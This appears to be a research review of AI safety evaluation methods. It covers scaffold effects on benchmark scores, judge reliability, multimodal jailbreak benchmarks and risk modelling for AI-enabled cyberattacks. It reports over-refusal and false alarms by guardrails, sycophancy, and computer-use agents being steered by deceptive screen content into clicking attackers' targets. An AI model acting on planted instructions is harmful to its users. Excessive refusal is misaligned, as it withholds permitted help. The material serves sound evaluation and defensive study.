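Across all benchmarks and models combined, 75.9% of responses were safe in direct use, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance that a change of less than 2 points was too small to matter in practice, and the changes with ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold fall within that limit even after allowing for statistical error. With map-reduce, the safe rate fell by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe response in every 14 on this mix of questions.

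The pooled figures hide larger changes on individual benchmarks. The table shows changes from direct use in percentage points, rounded to whole numbers:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| TruthfulQA | +1 | +4 | −19 |
| Sycophancy | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5 | 0 | +7 |

The multi-agent scaffold is "within 2 points" only because its gain on TruthfulQA offsets much of its loss on BBQ. A company using the scaffold to screen job applicants should judge it by its BBQ result rather than the average.

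The multi-agent scaffold's loss on BBQ came from passages that contain the answer, for instance by stating which of two people is stronger. Accuracy on these fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. On passages that leave the answer open, the share of correct "unknown" answers rose from 96.8% to 98.6%, so the loss isn't a rise in the obvious kind of prejudice. A critic looking for bias seems to push the model towards "unknown" even when the passage is clear.

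In a further experiment, Gringras kept the number of model calls constant and changed only how insistently the instructions told the model to look for a problem. Insistent instructions to check for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2 to 22 points, while insistent instructions to check for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all six, by up to 19 points. Mild instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model, so the wording of a scaffold's prompts can affect accuracy more than the number of steps.

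### How map-reduce loses the answer options

BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test are multiple-choice, but the map-reduce scaffold usually drops the answer options before the questions reach the workers. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs, some of them on questions without options, and found option labels in the input to the first step in 75 runs. The labels reached none of the first workers, 3 of the 148 second workers and 5 of the 125 third workers. The workers therefore answer an open-ended question, and the final call has to turn their answers into a choice of A, B or C.

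Gringras tested how much this matters by giving the options back to the workers, with a note to consider them, and rerunning 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models.

| Model | Safe answers in direct use | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
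| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

The five models lost 173 safe answers in total under map-reduce, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, about 60%. Opus recovered nearly all of its lost answers, while Llama recovered none. The missing options therefore probably explain much, but not all, of the fall on these two benchmarks, though the added note may also have helped in other ways. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause. When Gringras asked models to reason step by step without splitting up the question, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points.

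The 7.3-point drop applies to these tests when run through this scaffold, but other map-reduce software may behave differently. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, scores fell 28 points with Gringras's version, whose workers don't see the original question, and 4 points with a version from the popular LangChain toolkit, whose workers do. An evaluator can easily check a product for this fault by logging the input to each model call.

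These results have other limitations. Gringras built the software mainly with the help of Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Excluding Opus from the analysis shrinks the map-reduce drop to 5.6 points, but it remains clear. The scaffolds had no web search or memory, so the near-zero pooled result for ReAct may not hold for agents that have them. None of the four benchmarks tests for severe hazards such as help with weapons.

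### Multiple choice against open-ended answers

The lost options raised the question of how much the answer format matters by itself. To test this, Gringras gave five models 220 questions, each with and without options.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
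| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Removing the answer options raised scores on the three safety tests by about 5 to 20 points but lowered them on MMLU. The drop makes sense because recognising a right answer is usually easier than producing one. The difference was small on the test of facts about AI, but that test has only ten questions, so the result isn't evidence that format doesn't matter there.

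These differences reflect a change in scorer as well as format. A program scores multiple-choice answers by reading the chosen letter, but a language model has to judge open-ended ones. A lenient judge would produce a gap even if the models behaved identically in both formats. A language-model audit of 30 open-ended BBQ answers found no leniency, but that is far from conclusive. It is safest to treat the 5 to 20 points as the effect of changing the whole testing procedure.

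Changing the answer format can also reverse how two models rank. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 resisted the user's opinion in 57.1% of multiple-choice answers and Opus 4.6 in 42.1%. In open-ended answers, the rates were 60.0% for GPT-5.2 and 75.0% for Opus 4.6. The open-ended rates are probably more relevant to chatbots, since people rarely give a chatbot a list of opinions to choose from.

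Desai and colleagues found signs of the same effect across separate benchmarks. When they predicted how similarly two benchmarks would rank models, a shared scoring format was about twice as strong a predictor as a shared concept. For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like open-ended tests of refusal.

Open-ended answers are also harder for software to score correctly. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a detector that searched for set phrases labelled under 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones, while a language-model judge agreed closely with human raters on the same task. Gringras compared a keyword-based scorer with a language-model judge on five exploratory findings and found that relying on the keyword scorer would have created, reversed or exaggerated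 four of them. For instance, one of DeepSeek's scores fell by 14.2 points under the keyword scorer but rose by 3.6 under the judge.

One simple error that Gringras caught was in a scoring program that looked for a single capital letter as the model's answer, so it read "I can determine that…" as a choice of option I. This produced a 48-point gap between two commercial agent toolkits, one of which tended to elicit full sentences. Fixing the error reduced the gap to 15 points. Gringras found the bug by reading the raw responses, after no statistical check had revealed it.

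### Opposite shifts on the same questions

The map-reduce scaffold barely changed the average sycophancy score (the share of answers that resist the user's opinion), which went from 33.8% in direct use to 34.2%. But Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, and Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. These were the best and worst models in direct use, and the scaffold narrowed the gap between them from 38 points to 2.4.

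The loss of answer options can't easily explain Opus's sycophancy result under map-reduce. Opus did much better on sycophancy when Gringras removed the options altogether, so its score should have risen if map-reduce had only made the test open-ended.

Gringras looked for another explanation in the sub-questions. When they mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, 74.6% of the final answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3% when they didn't. Opus's sub-questions mentioned them for half of the items and Llama's for a quarter. Perhaps Opus breaks a question down more thoroughly and so passes more of the user's views on to the workers. However, Gringras found this pattern after the fact, and the items whose sub-questions mentioned the user's views may have been more prone to sycophancy anyway. This explanation also doesn't account for why Llama improved so much.

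A developer can't estimate how a model will score with a scaffold by subtracting a standard amount from its direct-use score, because some models score higher with the scaffold. Someone has to test the actual combination of model and scaffold.

### How far does an average score generalise?

When scores depend on many conditions, an evaluator can average over them to compare how safe models are. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, estimates how reliable that comparison is.

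Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 on one test and 60, 50 and 40 on a harder one. The order is the same on both tests, and the averages of 75, 65 and 55 reflect a consistent difference. If the models instead scored 40, 50 and 60 on the harder test, all three would average 65, and the scores would provide no evidence that any of them is safer in general. Rankings become unreliable because of interactions like this, where a model does better on some tests than its overall level would predict and worse on others, and not because some tests are harder.

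The theory splits the variation in scores into parts. For models tested on *b* benchmarks in *s* scaffolds, the generalizability coefficient is

G = V(model) ÷ [V(model) + V(model × benchmark)/*b* + V(model × scaffold)/*s* + V(rest)/(*b* × *s*)]

V(model) is the variance of the models' underlying average scores, each taken over all the benchmarks and scaffolds the study could have included. The other terms are the variances of the interactions, which shrink as the evaluator averages over more conditions. G ranges from 0 to 1 and is roughly the expected correlation between the study's average scores and the averages from a new set of similar benchmarks and scaffolds.

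Gringras applied this to the five models with complete data, across four benchmarks and four conditions (direct use and the three scaffolds), and estimated G at 0.251. V(model) was about 0.0007, which corresponds to typical differences between models of 2.6 percentage points. Together, these values imply an error variance of about 0.0021, or typical errors of 4.5 points. Most of the error came from the interaction between models and benchmarks, meaning that the models differed more in which benchmarks they did well on than in how well they did overall.

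The 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879 because five models are too few to estimate precisely how much models differ. Gringras calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing five models at random from the five, with repeats allowed, and recalculating G each time. G is near zero when the drawn models have similar averages and high when their averages differ widely. The estimate also depends heavily on which data are included. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy test, and 0.00 with the records that Gringras later removed as faulty.

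Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite Gringras's work as showing "near-zero" generalizability, but the revised analysis doesn't support that. Its interval includes zero, so the average score could be worthless, but the interval is equally compatible with a score that is quite reliable. The 0.251 figure does not mean that safety scores are 25% reliable. The result is still a reason not to approve a model on a single average, since anyone relying on that number ought to have evidence that it is reliable, and this analysis provides none.

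Gringras also uses the formula to project that G would rise to 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates the same point for judge models, using simulated grades for short texts by learners of English. When one judge model graded the texts five times with the same instructions, agreement between its grades was about 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Yet G for a single grade was only 0.74, because other judge models and other wordings of the instructions would have ranked the texts differently. Averaging five repeats raised G to 0.78, while averaging four grades, from two judge models with two wordings each, raised it to 0.88.

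An evaluator who calls a result "reproducible" because the same judge gave it five times has checked only one source of error. In Kishore's simulation, disagreement between judge models was a larger source of error. Even a high G doesn't make a score valid. Kishore built a preference for long texts into all the simulated judges, and they agreed partly because they shared it.

G also covers only rankings. If a judge is equally strict with every model, every score drops but the order stays the same. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that on MT-Bench, a test of general chat quality, differences in strictness between judges made up more than 94% of the variance in a model's benchmark score when one judge scored one response per question. Such differences are harmless for choosing the better of two models, but they matter a great deal for a fixed limit, such as the acceptance tiers in the EU's Code of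 Practice, because changing the judge could change whether a provider passes.

### What stayed stable

Some scorers were much steadier than others when Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed the prompts. JailbreakBench's scorer, which requires specific harmful details, had an average standard deviation of 0.056. HEx-PHI's, which refers to a written policy and a defined scale, had 0.090. HarmEval's, which uses a broad standard of "ethical concern", and StrongREJECT's, which combines ratings, each had about 0.14. A strict scorer has less room to vary because it labels few responses unsafe, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because StrongREJECT gave similarly low scores on its own prompts and varied far more. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer was stable but useless because it gave nearly the same result for everything.

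Agreement between scorers also depended on the prompts. It was highest for those from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, whose developers had selected requests that a model can answer specifically, and lowest for those from HarmEval, which its developers had filtered for toxic language.

The extremes of the rankings were also stable. Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest of the 13 models in every combination that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared, and two of the abliterated models stayed among the four least safe. In the middle, WiroAI-Finance, a fine-tune for finance, ranged over nine places, and a medical fine-tune ranged over six. Zhang found a similar pattern with larger models: DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all 12 versions of the judge's instructions, while the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied. A benchmark scorer that can distinguish between models at all will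 therefore probably identify one with almost no safeguards, but most buyers are choosing between models in the middle, where rankings vary more.

Results were steadier for concrete harms than for harms that depend on context. In the 5 × 5 experiment, different benchmarks' rankings correlated at about 0.78 or higher for fraud, malware, physical harm and three other categories. In Zhang's experiment, the judge found no harmful responses to any of the 25 harassment requests, however the instructions were worded. That constant rate of zero is weak evidence against the poor agreement that Khan and Hadfield-Menell found for hate and harassment. Cybercrime is a better example of stability, because the judge called 15% of those responses harmful on average and the rate varied by only 3.5 points across the 12 versions of the instructions.

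## Experiments that present the same request in different modalities

Many general-purpose models accept images, speech and video as well as text, so people can make the same request in several forms. A model's score on a text benchmark may not apply to the other forms, and comparing it with a score on an image benchmark doesn't show whether the form of the request affects the model's answers. In a hypothetical case, a model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests on a text benchmark about fraud and 20% on an image benchmark about weapons. The gap may come from the images, the subject matter or the scorers.

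In a parallel test, the evaluator converts each request into several modalities and uses the same scorer for all of them. This removes most of the ambiguity about why harmful rates differ between modalities. If the rate rises from 5% in one modality to 20% in another, the form of the input is the likely cause, as long as the conversion preserved the meaning. For example, if a picture meant to show counterfeit banknotes looks like ordinary money, the model is answering a different request.

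### One request in 24 forms

*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents 972 harmful requests in 24 forms each, for a total of 23,328 test cases. The requests fall into eight categories, including fraud, hate speech and malware. Four of the forms use a single modality (text, image, video or audio), eight combine text with one other modality, and 12 combine text and audio with an image or a video.

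Two language models checked whether the generated images and videos matched the original requests. About 81% of the images and 73% of the videos passed the first time. The researchers regenerated the rest, and human reviewers decided the last 96 cases. The check was simpler for speech because software could transcribe the recording and compare the words. The spoken versions therefore match the original requests almost exactly, while the images and videos match them only approximately.

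The researchers tested seven open models and four of Google's Gemini models. All 11 gave harmful answers more often when a request combined text, audio and pictures than when it used a single modality, but the size of the increase varied widely. For MiniCPM-o 2.6, a small open model, the rate of harmful answers was 18% with one modality, 47% with two and 60% with three. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 7%, 9% and 11%.

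### Why failure to understand must not count as safety

These rates count only the cases in which the model understood the input:

conditional attack success rate = harmful answers to understood inputs ÷ understood inputs

conditional refusal rate = refusals of understood inputs ÷ understood inputs

Pan and colleagues check whether a model has understood an input by asking it a separate, harmless question about what it perceives. Five language models vote on whether its description matches the original request. They also vote on whether the model's answer to the request is harmful and whether it is a refusal, and human reviewers decide the cases that split three to two.

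In an invented example, two models each receive 100 harmful spoken requests. Model A understands 40 and gives harmful answers to 20 of those. Model B understands all 100 and gives harmful answers to 30. The ordinary attack success rates are 20% for A and 30% for B, so A looks safer. The conditional rates, which count only the requests each model understood, are 50% for A and 30% for B. If A's developer improves its speech understanding and changes nothing else, A will probably become the more harmful model. Similarly, agents that fail at harmful tasks on AgentHarm because they lack the ability look safer than they are.

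The ordinary rate is still the right one for estimating how much harm model A does today. Conditioning on understanding also weakens the parallel design. If a model understands 900 of the requests as text but only 500 as video, the two conditional rates are calculated from different sets of requests, and the 500 may well be the simpler ones. An evaluator could fix this by comparing only the requests that the model understood in every form.

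Language models judged whether each response was harmful by majority vote, which is another source of error. In a sample of 500 responses, their verdict matched the human consensus 89.6% of the time, so a gap of two or three points between modalities is weak evidence of a real difference.

### Level and consistency

Pan and colleagues combine the two conditional rates into one number:

Safety-score = (1 − attack success rate) × (1 + 0.5 × refusal rate) ÷ 1.5

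The formula can rank a model that sometimes gives harmful answers above one that never does. A model that refuses every request scores 1. A model that gives harmful answers to 20% of requests and refuses the rest scores 0.75, but a model that never gives a harmful answer and never refuses, perhaps because it steers the conversation somewhere harmless, scores only 0.67. The score is therefore best read alongside the rate of harmful answers.

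A second metric describes how much a model's safety depends on the form of the input. If σ is the standard deviation of the model's 24 Safety-scores, then

consistency = exp(−5σ)

A model that scores the same in every form has a consistency of 1. The factor of 5 is a choice that spreads the results out. It makes the published values hard to interpret directly, but readers can recover σ with σ = −ln(consistency) ÷ 5.

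| Model | Average Safety-score | Score in its worst form | Consistency | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| VITA-1.5 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Unified-IO2 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.04 |

Unified-IO2 has the highest consistency of the 11 models but the lowest average safety, so it is consistently unsafe. VITA-1.5 has the lowest consistency, but its safety score on the form of request it handles worst is still higher than Unified-IO2's average. Making a model safer on text alone could lower its consistency without making anyone worse off. The consistency score is therefore useful only alongside the average safety score. For deliberate misuse, the worst-form score is probably more informative than either, since an attacker can choose the form of the request.

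Some of the printed Safety-scores don't follow from the printed rates. For inputs that combine text, audio and pictures, Gemini 3 Pro's mean attack success rate is 27.54% and its mean refusal rate is 63.52%. The formula gives

(1 − 0.2754) × (1 + 0.5 × 0.6352) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.64

but the table prints 0.75. Averaging the scores of 12 forms is not quite the same as scoring the average rates, but that can account for a difference of 0.08 at the very most. The model's score in its worst form, 0.60, does fit the formula.

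Either the rates or the scores could be wrong. If the rates are right, Gemini 3 Pro's overall average is about 0.69 instead of the published 0.78, and its consistency is at most about 0.68 instead of 0.79. The published scores tie it with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on average safety, but the corrected average puts it clearly behind. This agrees with the harmful rates for the three-modality inputs, which are 28% for Gemini 3 Pro and 11% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

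### When the meaning is split between image and text

The harmful content in Omni-SafetyBench is explicit in every form. Sometimes, though, a picture and a question are alarming only in combination. For example, a user might send a photograph of household chemicals that are dangerous to mix and ask whether "these" can go into a garden sprayer.

*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 7,405 image-text items, of which 1,087 concern safety. For 13 of the models, it also included a text-only control, in which a language model had rewritten the picture and the question as one sentence. Twelve of the 13 gave a smaller share of safe responses with the picture than without it, although for Qwen3-VL-8B the difference was only 0.2 points. The largest drop was 13.8 points, for Ovis2.5-9B, from 50.0% without the picture to 36.2% with it. The share rose only for MiniCPM 4.5, by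 4.7 points.

The gap isolates the effect of modality less well than Omni-SafetyBench does. The rewritten sentence already combines the two halves of the request, so the model no longer has to connect them. A fairer control would describe the picture in one sentence and ask the question in another, leaving the model to infer how they relate.

The choice of items probably also exaggerates the gap. For part of the safety set, Liu and colleagues kept only items for which one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had given an unsafe or doubtful answer to the image version. Selecting items because a model failed them with a picture tends to make models look worse with pictures. The bias may be modest, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B's own gap of −9.3 points is close to the median of −8.3.

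CSR-Bench also reports gaps for social bias and for refusing harmless requests, but these are hard to use because the paper gives two different sets of scores for them. For example, Gemma 3 4B's bias score is 22.8% in one table and 44.4% in another. The paper's safety scores are consistent between the two sets.

### Agents that read the screen

An agent that operates a computer often works from screenshots, so misleading content on the screen can change what it does. *MMA-SafetyBench* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on ordinary tasks in which the agent saw something deceptive, such as a false system alert. The benchmark has 1,083 cases in five settings. On web pages, desktops and phones, an attack succeeds if the agent chooses to click on the attacker's target. With documents and videos, it succeeds if the agent's output contains what the attacker wanted.

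The table gives the average attack success rate of the nine models under three sets of instructions, in rounded percentages.

| Setting | Original instructions | Neutral instructions | Safety-first instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 43 | 38 | 13 |
| Documents | 49 | 45 | 14 |
| Mobile | 51 | 46 | 15 |
| Desktop | 64 | 59 | 30 |
| Video | 69 | 64 | 26 |

The rows differ in their tasks, attacks and definitions of success, and all 191 video cases come from just 13 videos, so the highest rate in the first column doesn't mean that video is the most dangerous input for agents. Under safety-first instructions, desktop tasks have the highest rate instead.

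Comparisons across a row are much better controlled, since the cases stay the same. Some of the original instructions told agents to trust on-screen prompts or comply with administrative notices, which could have inflated the original figures. The neutral instructions remove that advice and warn agents not to give such messages priority, but the overall average falls only from 55% to 51%. Telling the agent to put safety first lowers it to 20%. Without any attack, the agents completed 84% of the tasks on average.

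An agent can also appear safe in these experiments because it is incompetent. In one desktop case, the agent announced that it would click the attacker's "AUTHORIZE" button but gave coordinates that missed it, so the attack counted as a failure. Cui and colleagues therefore report two rates. The first counts only successful attacks, and the second also counts cases where the agent accepted the attacker's instruction but missed its target, abandoned its task or produced unusable output. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on desktop tasks, the first rate is 43% and the second is 79%.

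The second rate probably overstates the danger, because an agent that sees a suspicious alert and stops work could count as compromised. The share of cases in which Claude adopted the attacker's goal is presumably between the two rates. Neither rate measures damage, because the researchers recorded which click the agent chose but did not check what would have happened next.

### How far safety training carries over

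If training on one modality made a model safe in all of them, developers could rely on text data, which is plentiful. Pan and colleagues tested this by training MiniCPM-o 2.6 on different safety datasets and then giving it the same requests in four forms. These are its Safety-scores, which do agree with the formula:

| Safety training | Text | Image and text | Speech and text | Image, speech and text |
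|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Text only (HH-Harmless) | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Images with text (VLGuard) | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

Text-only training closed 48% of the gap to a perfect score on text, but only about a quarter of the gap on images with text. Training on images with text helped a good deal more, even on speech, which that dataset doesn't contain. Safety training therefore transfers partly across modalities, and how much depends on the training data. The two datasets differ in content, training method and modality, so we can't tell from the table whether the images caused the larger improvement.

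A similar question arises for guardrails, separate models that flag unsafe inputs. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a guardrail on three of the four modalities and tested it on the fourth. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, as percentages.

| Modality tested | Included in safety training | Left out of safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
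| Image | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

The printed averages, 81.8 and 79.4, leave out the audio row. The averages over all four rows are 77.5 and 75.8, so leaving a modality out of safety training lowered the average by less than two points.

That is good evidence of transfer, but the guardrail's base model, Qwen2.5-Omni, could already process all four modalities. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether lessons about safety carry over to a kind of input that is new to the model. Part of the audio test also consists of text prompts read aloud by software, and Zhu and colleagues found that leaving out the text data hurt performance specifically on those items.

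Results on new data are less encouraging. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) compared 15 guardrails and general-purpose models on 183,977 inputs from 37 sources. The larger OmniGuard model caught 86% of the unsafe text inputs in one comparison, 93% of the unsafe images and 95% of the unsafe audio clips. It caught only 26% of the unsafe videos that came without text, although its safety training had included video. The change of dataset seems to have mattered far more here than whether the guardrail's training had included the modality.

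### False alarms

Omni-UBench includes two tests that can show whether a model has learned to recognise danger or just to object more often. Benchmarks that contain only harmful requests, such as Omni-SafetyBench, can't distinguish between these.

In one experiment, Wang, Chen and colleagues paired harmless images, audio and videos with harmless instructions worded like known attacks. On average, the models wrongly flagged 46% of the inputs with images, 29% of those with audio and 39% of those with video. Because the instructions differ between the three sets, these differences are little evidence of an effect of modality, but all three rates would be too high for a product whose users often phrase requests this way.

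The other test replaces an unsafe input with a blank of the same size, such as a white image or a silent recording. A guardrail should let the blank through, because it contains nothing unsafe. The average false-alarm rates were 17% for text, 26% for images, 23% for audio and 8% for video, but results varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and MiMo-V2.5 raised almost no false alarms on blanks, while Qwen2.5-Omni-3B flagged 99% or more of the blank text, image and audio inputs and half of the blank videos.

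On unsafe videos without text, the average detection rate was 42%, compared with 86% to 90% for text, images and audio alone. Only Qwen2.5-Omni-3B (100%) and a guardrail called MultiGuard (98%) caught nearly all of the videos, and MultiGuard also flagged 55% of the blank videos. Without these two models, the average detection rate on video falls to 31%. Some of the misses may be failures to understand the video, which this test does not separate from failures of judgement.

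Safety training can also increase false alarms. When the researchers trained Qwen3-Omni-30B as a guardrail, its score for detecting attacks rose from 68 to 89 out of 100, but its false-alarm rate rose from 25% to 47% on harmless images with attack-like wording and from 19% to 49% on blank images. The training data contained no video, yet false alarms on harmless videos rose from 16% to 37%, so excessive caution seems to transfer between modalities too. MiniCPM-o 2.6's gains on harmful requests may also have come with more false alarms.

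### Generated images, audio and video

The experiments so far have varied the modality of the input, while the output was text or an action. Models that generate images or video need separate tests, and few comparable ones exist.

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that handle both text and images. The researchers wrote 781 descriptions of unsafe images and turned each into four tasks: generate the image from text, edit an existing image, combine two images, or edit an image over several turns. The intended image is the same in all four tasks, so the results can be compared directly. For GPT-5, the share of unsafe results was 26% from text, 29% for editing, 35% for combining and 31% for editing over several turns.

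OmniGen2, an open model, shows the opposite trend: its risk score falls from 56% when generating from text to 17% over several turns. The model may be more cautious in long exchanges, or it may lose track of what the user wants. Lee and colleagues note that their risk scores can't distinguish good safeguards from a failure to follow instructions, so they add another measure that can.

GPT-5 also produced unsafe text in 6% to 13% of cases, depending on the task, which is much less often than it produced unsafe images. The difference is suggestive, but the results are not directly comparable because the text tasks use a different set of 1,226 targets.

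*Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested four generators of video with sound on up to 11 combinations of text, image, audio and video inputs. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, a commercial service with its own safeguards, produced harmful clips for 34% of requests overall. The rate was 5.5% when the request combined an image, audio and video, and 65.9% when it combined text, audio and video.

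The two groups don't contain identical requests, so some of that gap could come from their content. The second group has 50 more requests of one attack type, but even if all 50 succeeded, the rate for the rest would still be about 61%. Another generator, LTX-2, produced harmful clips more often for the first group (93%) than for the second (84%), so the first group's requests were not simply harder to turn into harmful clips. The form of the input probably affects Seedance's safeguards a great deal, though only a test with identical requests could show how much.

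Scoring generated media is harder than scoring text. Three automated judges all agreed on only 62% of the clips, and they sometimes missed harm that came from the sound and picture together. Jiang and colleagues therefore had three human experts label all 32,592 clips, and all three agreed on 96%. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), a study of models that both understand and generate images, two automated judges of different sizes agreed on 88% to 92% of results overall and on 95% to 97% for malicious text. Both judges were versions of the same model, Qwen3-VL, so they may make the same mistakes.

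Results for models released in late 2026 are scarcer still. The newest models in Omni-SafetyBench are Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and MMA-SafetyBench, which appeared in October 2026, tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rather than their successors. None of these studies includes GPT-6.2 Astra, so although Gray Swan's profile reports low rates of broken safeguards for that model, no published study has tested it with the same requests in text, images and audio.

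## Expert risk models that turn test scores into estimates of harm

A test score is not a probability of harm, even if it holds up in every modality. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 40 hacking puzzles in the Cybench benchmark. That does not mean an attack using the model has a 55% chance of success, because the score contains no information about the attackers, their targets or the losses. A risk model adds this information. Touzet and colleagues use a definition in which a risk model lays out the steps from a source of danger to a harm, then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is.

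### Six steps from a score to an estimate

In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published a six-step method for building such models, illustrated with cyberattacks (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025).

The evaluator first chooses scenarios that each combine an actor, a target and a method, such as a criminal gang that uses ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) against small companies. Murray and colleagues started from lists that allow 560 combinations, so they kept only those that are realistic, historically common and likely to change with AI.

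The second step splits each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is then split into stages. If an attack needs every stage, its probability is

P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × P(stage 3 | stages 1 and 2) × …

where the bar means "given that". Small stages are easier to match with a benchmark. But an expert who judges a whole attack can allow for routes that nobody has listed, and some of that knowledge disappears when the evaluator asks only about particular stages.

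Third, the evaluator estimates a baseline, the risk without AI, from historical rates and case studies. A specialist reviews the numbers. To test one reviewer, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities in a model, and the reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and planted errors may be easier to spot than unintentional ones.

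In the fourth step, the evaluator links each factor to a key risk indicator, a measurement of the AI that gives indirect evidence about the factor. Murray and colleagues mostly use benchmarks, because they are cheap and work for many models. A suitable benchmark has tasks that resemble the relevant stage, that can be ranked by difficulty, and that current models can't all solve.

In the fifth step, experts consider a hypothetical AI for each of about five benchmark tasks. This AI can reliably solve that task and everything easier, but nothing harder. The experts then estimate the factor for attackers who have this AI. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group and answer again. This is a variant of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed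 in the 1950s.

Finally, a computer combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. It picks an expert at random, draws one value for every factor from that expert's ranges, calculates the annual loss and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how unsure the experts are about the average annual loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. Murray and colleagues therefore recommend modelling extreme events separately.

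### An invented example with fake invoices

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how a new model would change the losses of small companies that receive fake invoices from criminals. The key risk indicator is a benchmark of business letters, and the model can write the hardest letter in it. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI: best guess | With AI: 90% range |
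|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 to 40,000 |
| Invoice reaches the person who pays bills | 50% | 50% | Treated as known |
| That person believes it | 10% | 20% | 10% to 40% |
| The payment goes through | 40% | 40% | Treated as known |
| Loss per case | $5,000 | $5,000 | Treated as known |

Without AI, 2% of attempts succeed (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4), and the expected loss is 10,000 × 0.02 × $5,000 = $1 million a year. With AI, the best guesses give a success rate of 4% and an expected loss of $4 million a year.

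If the evaluator knew there would be exactly 20,000 attempts, the estimated loss would still range from $2 million to $8 million, because it is uncertain whether people would believe the invoices. Uncertainty about the number of attempts widens that range. When a simulation draws the two factors independently, from distributions in which halving and doubling are equally likely, 90% of the results lie between about $1.5 million and $10.7 million. The average result, $4.8 million, is above the best guess because the high results are further from that guess than the low ones.

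The two factors may not be independent, though. If AI-written invoices turn out to be very convincing, more criminals will probably send them. In the extreme case, where both factors always rise and fall together, the range is $1 million to $16 million.

### Nine experts and one ransomware scenario

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed to take part. One scenario can require 50 estimates from each expert, so the panel covered only ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds.

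The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder.

The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from the group's average should arguably give a wider range. Murray and colleagues calculated the correlation between that distance and the width of the range for each expert. It varied from 0.08 to 0.80, with an average of 0.38. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline.

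In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

The best AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates rose again for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks used, Cybench and BountyBench. The increases came mainly from additional attacks in some scenarios and mainly from more successful or more damaging attacks in others.

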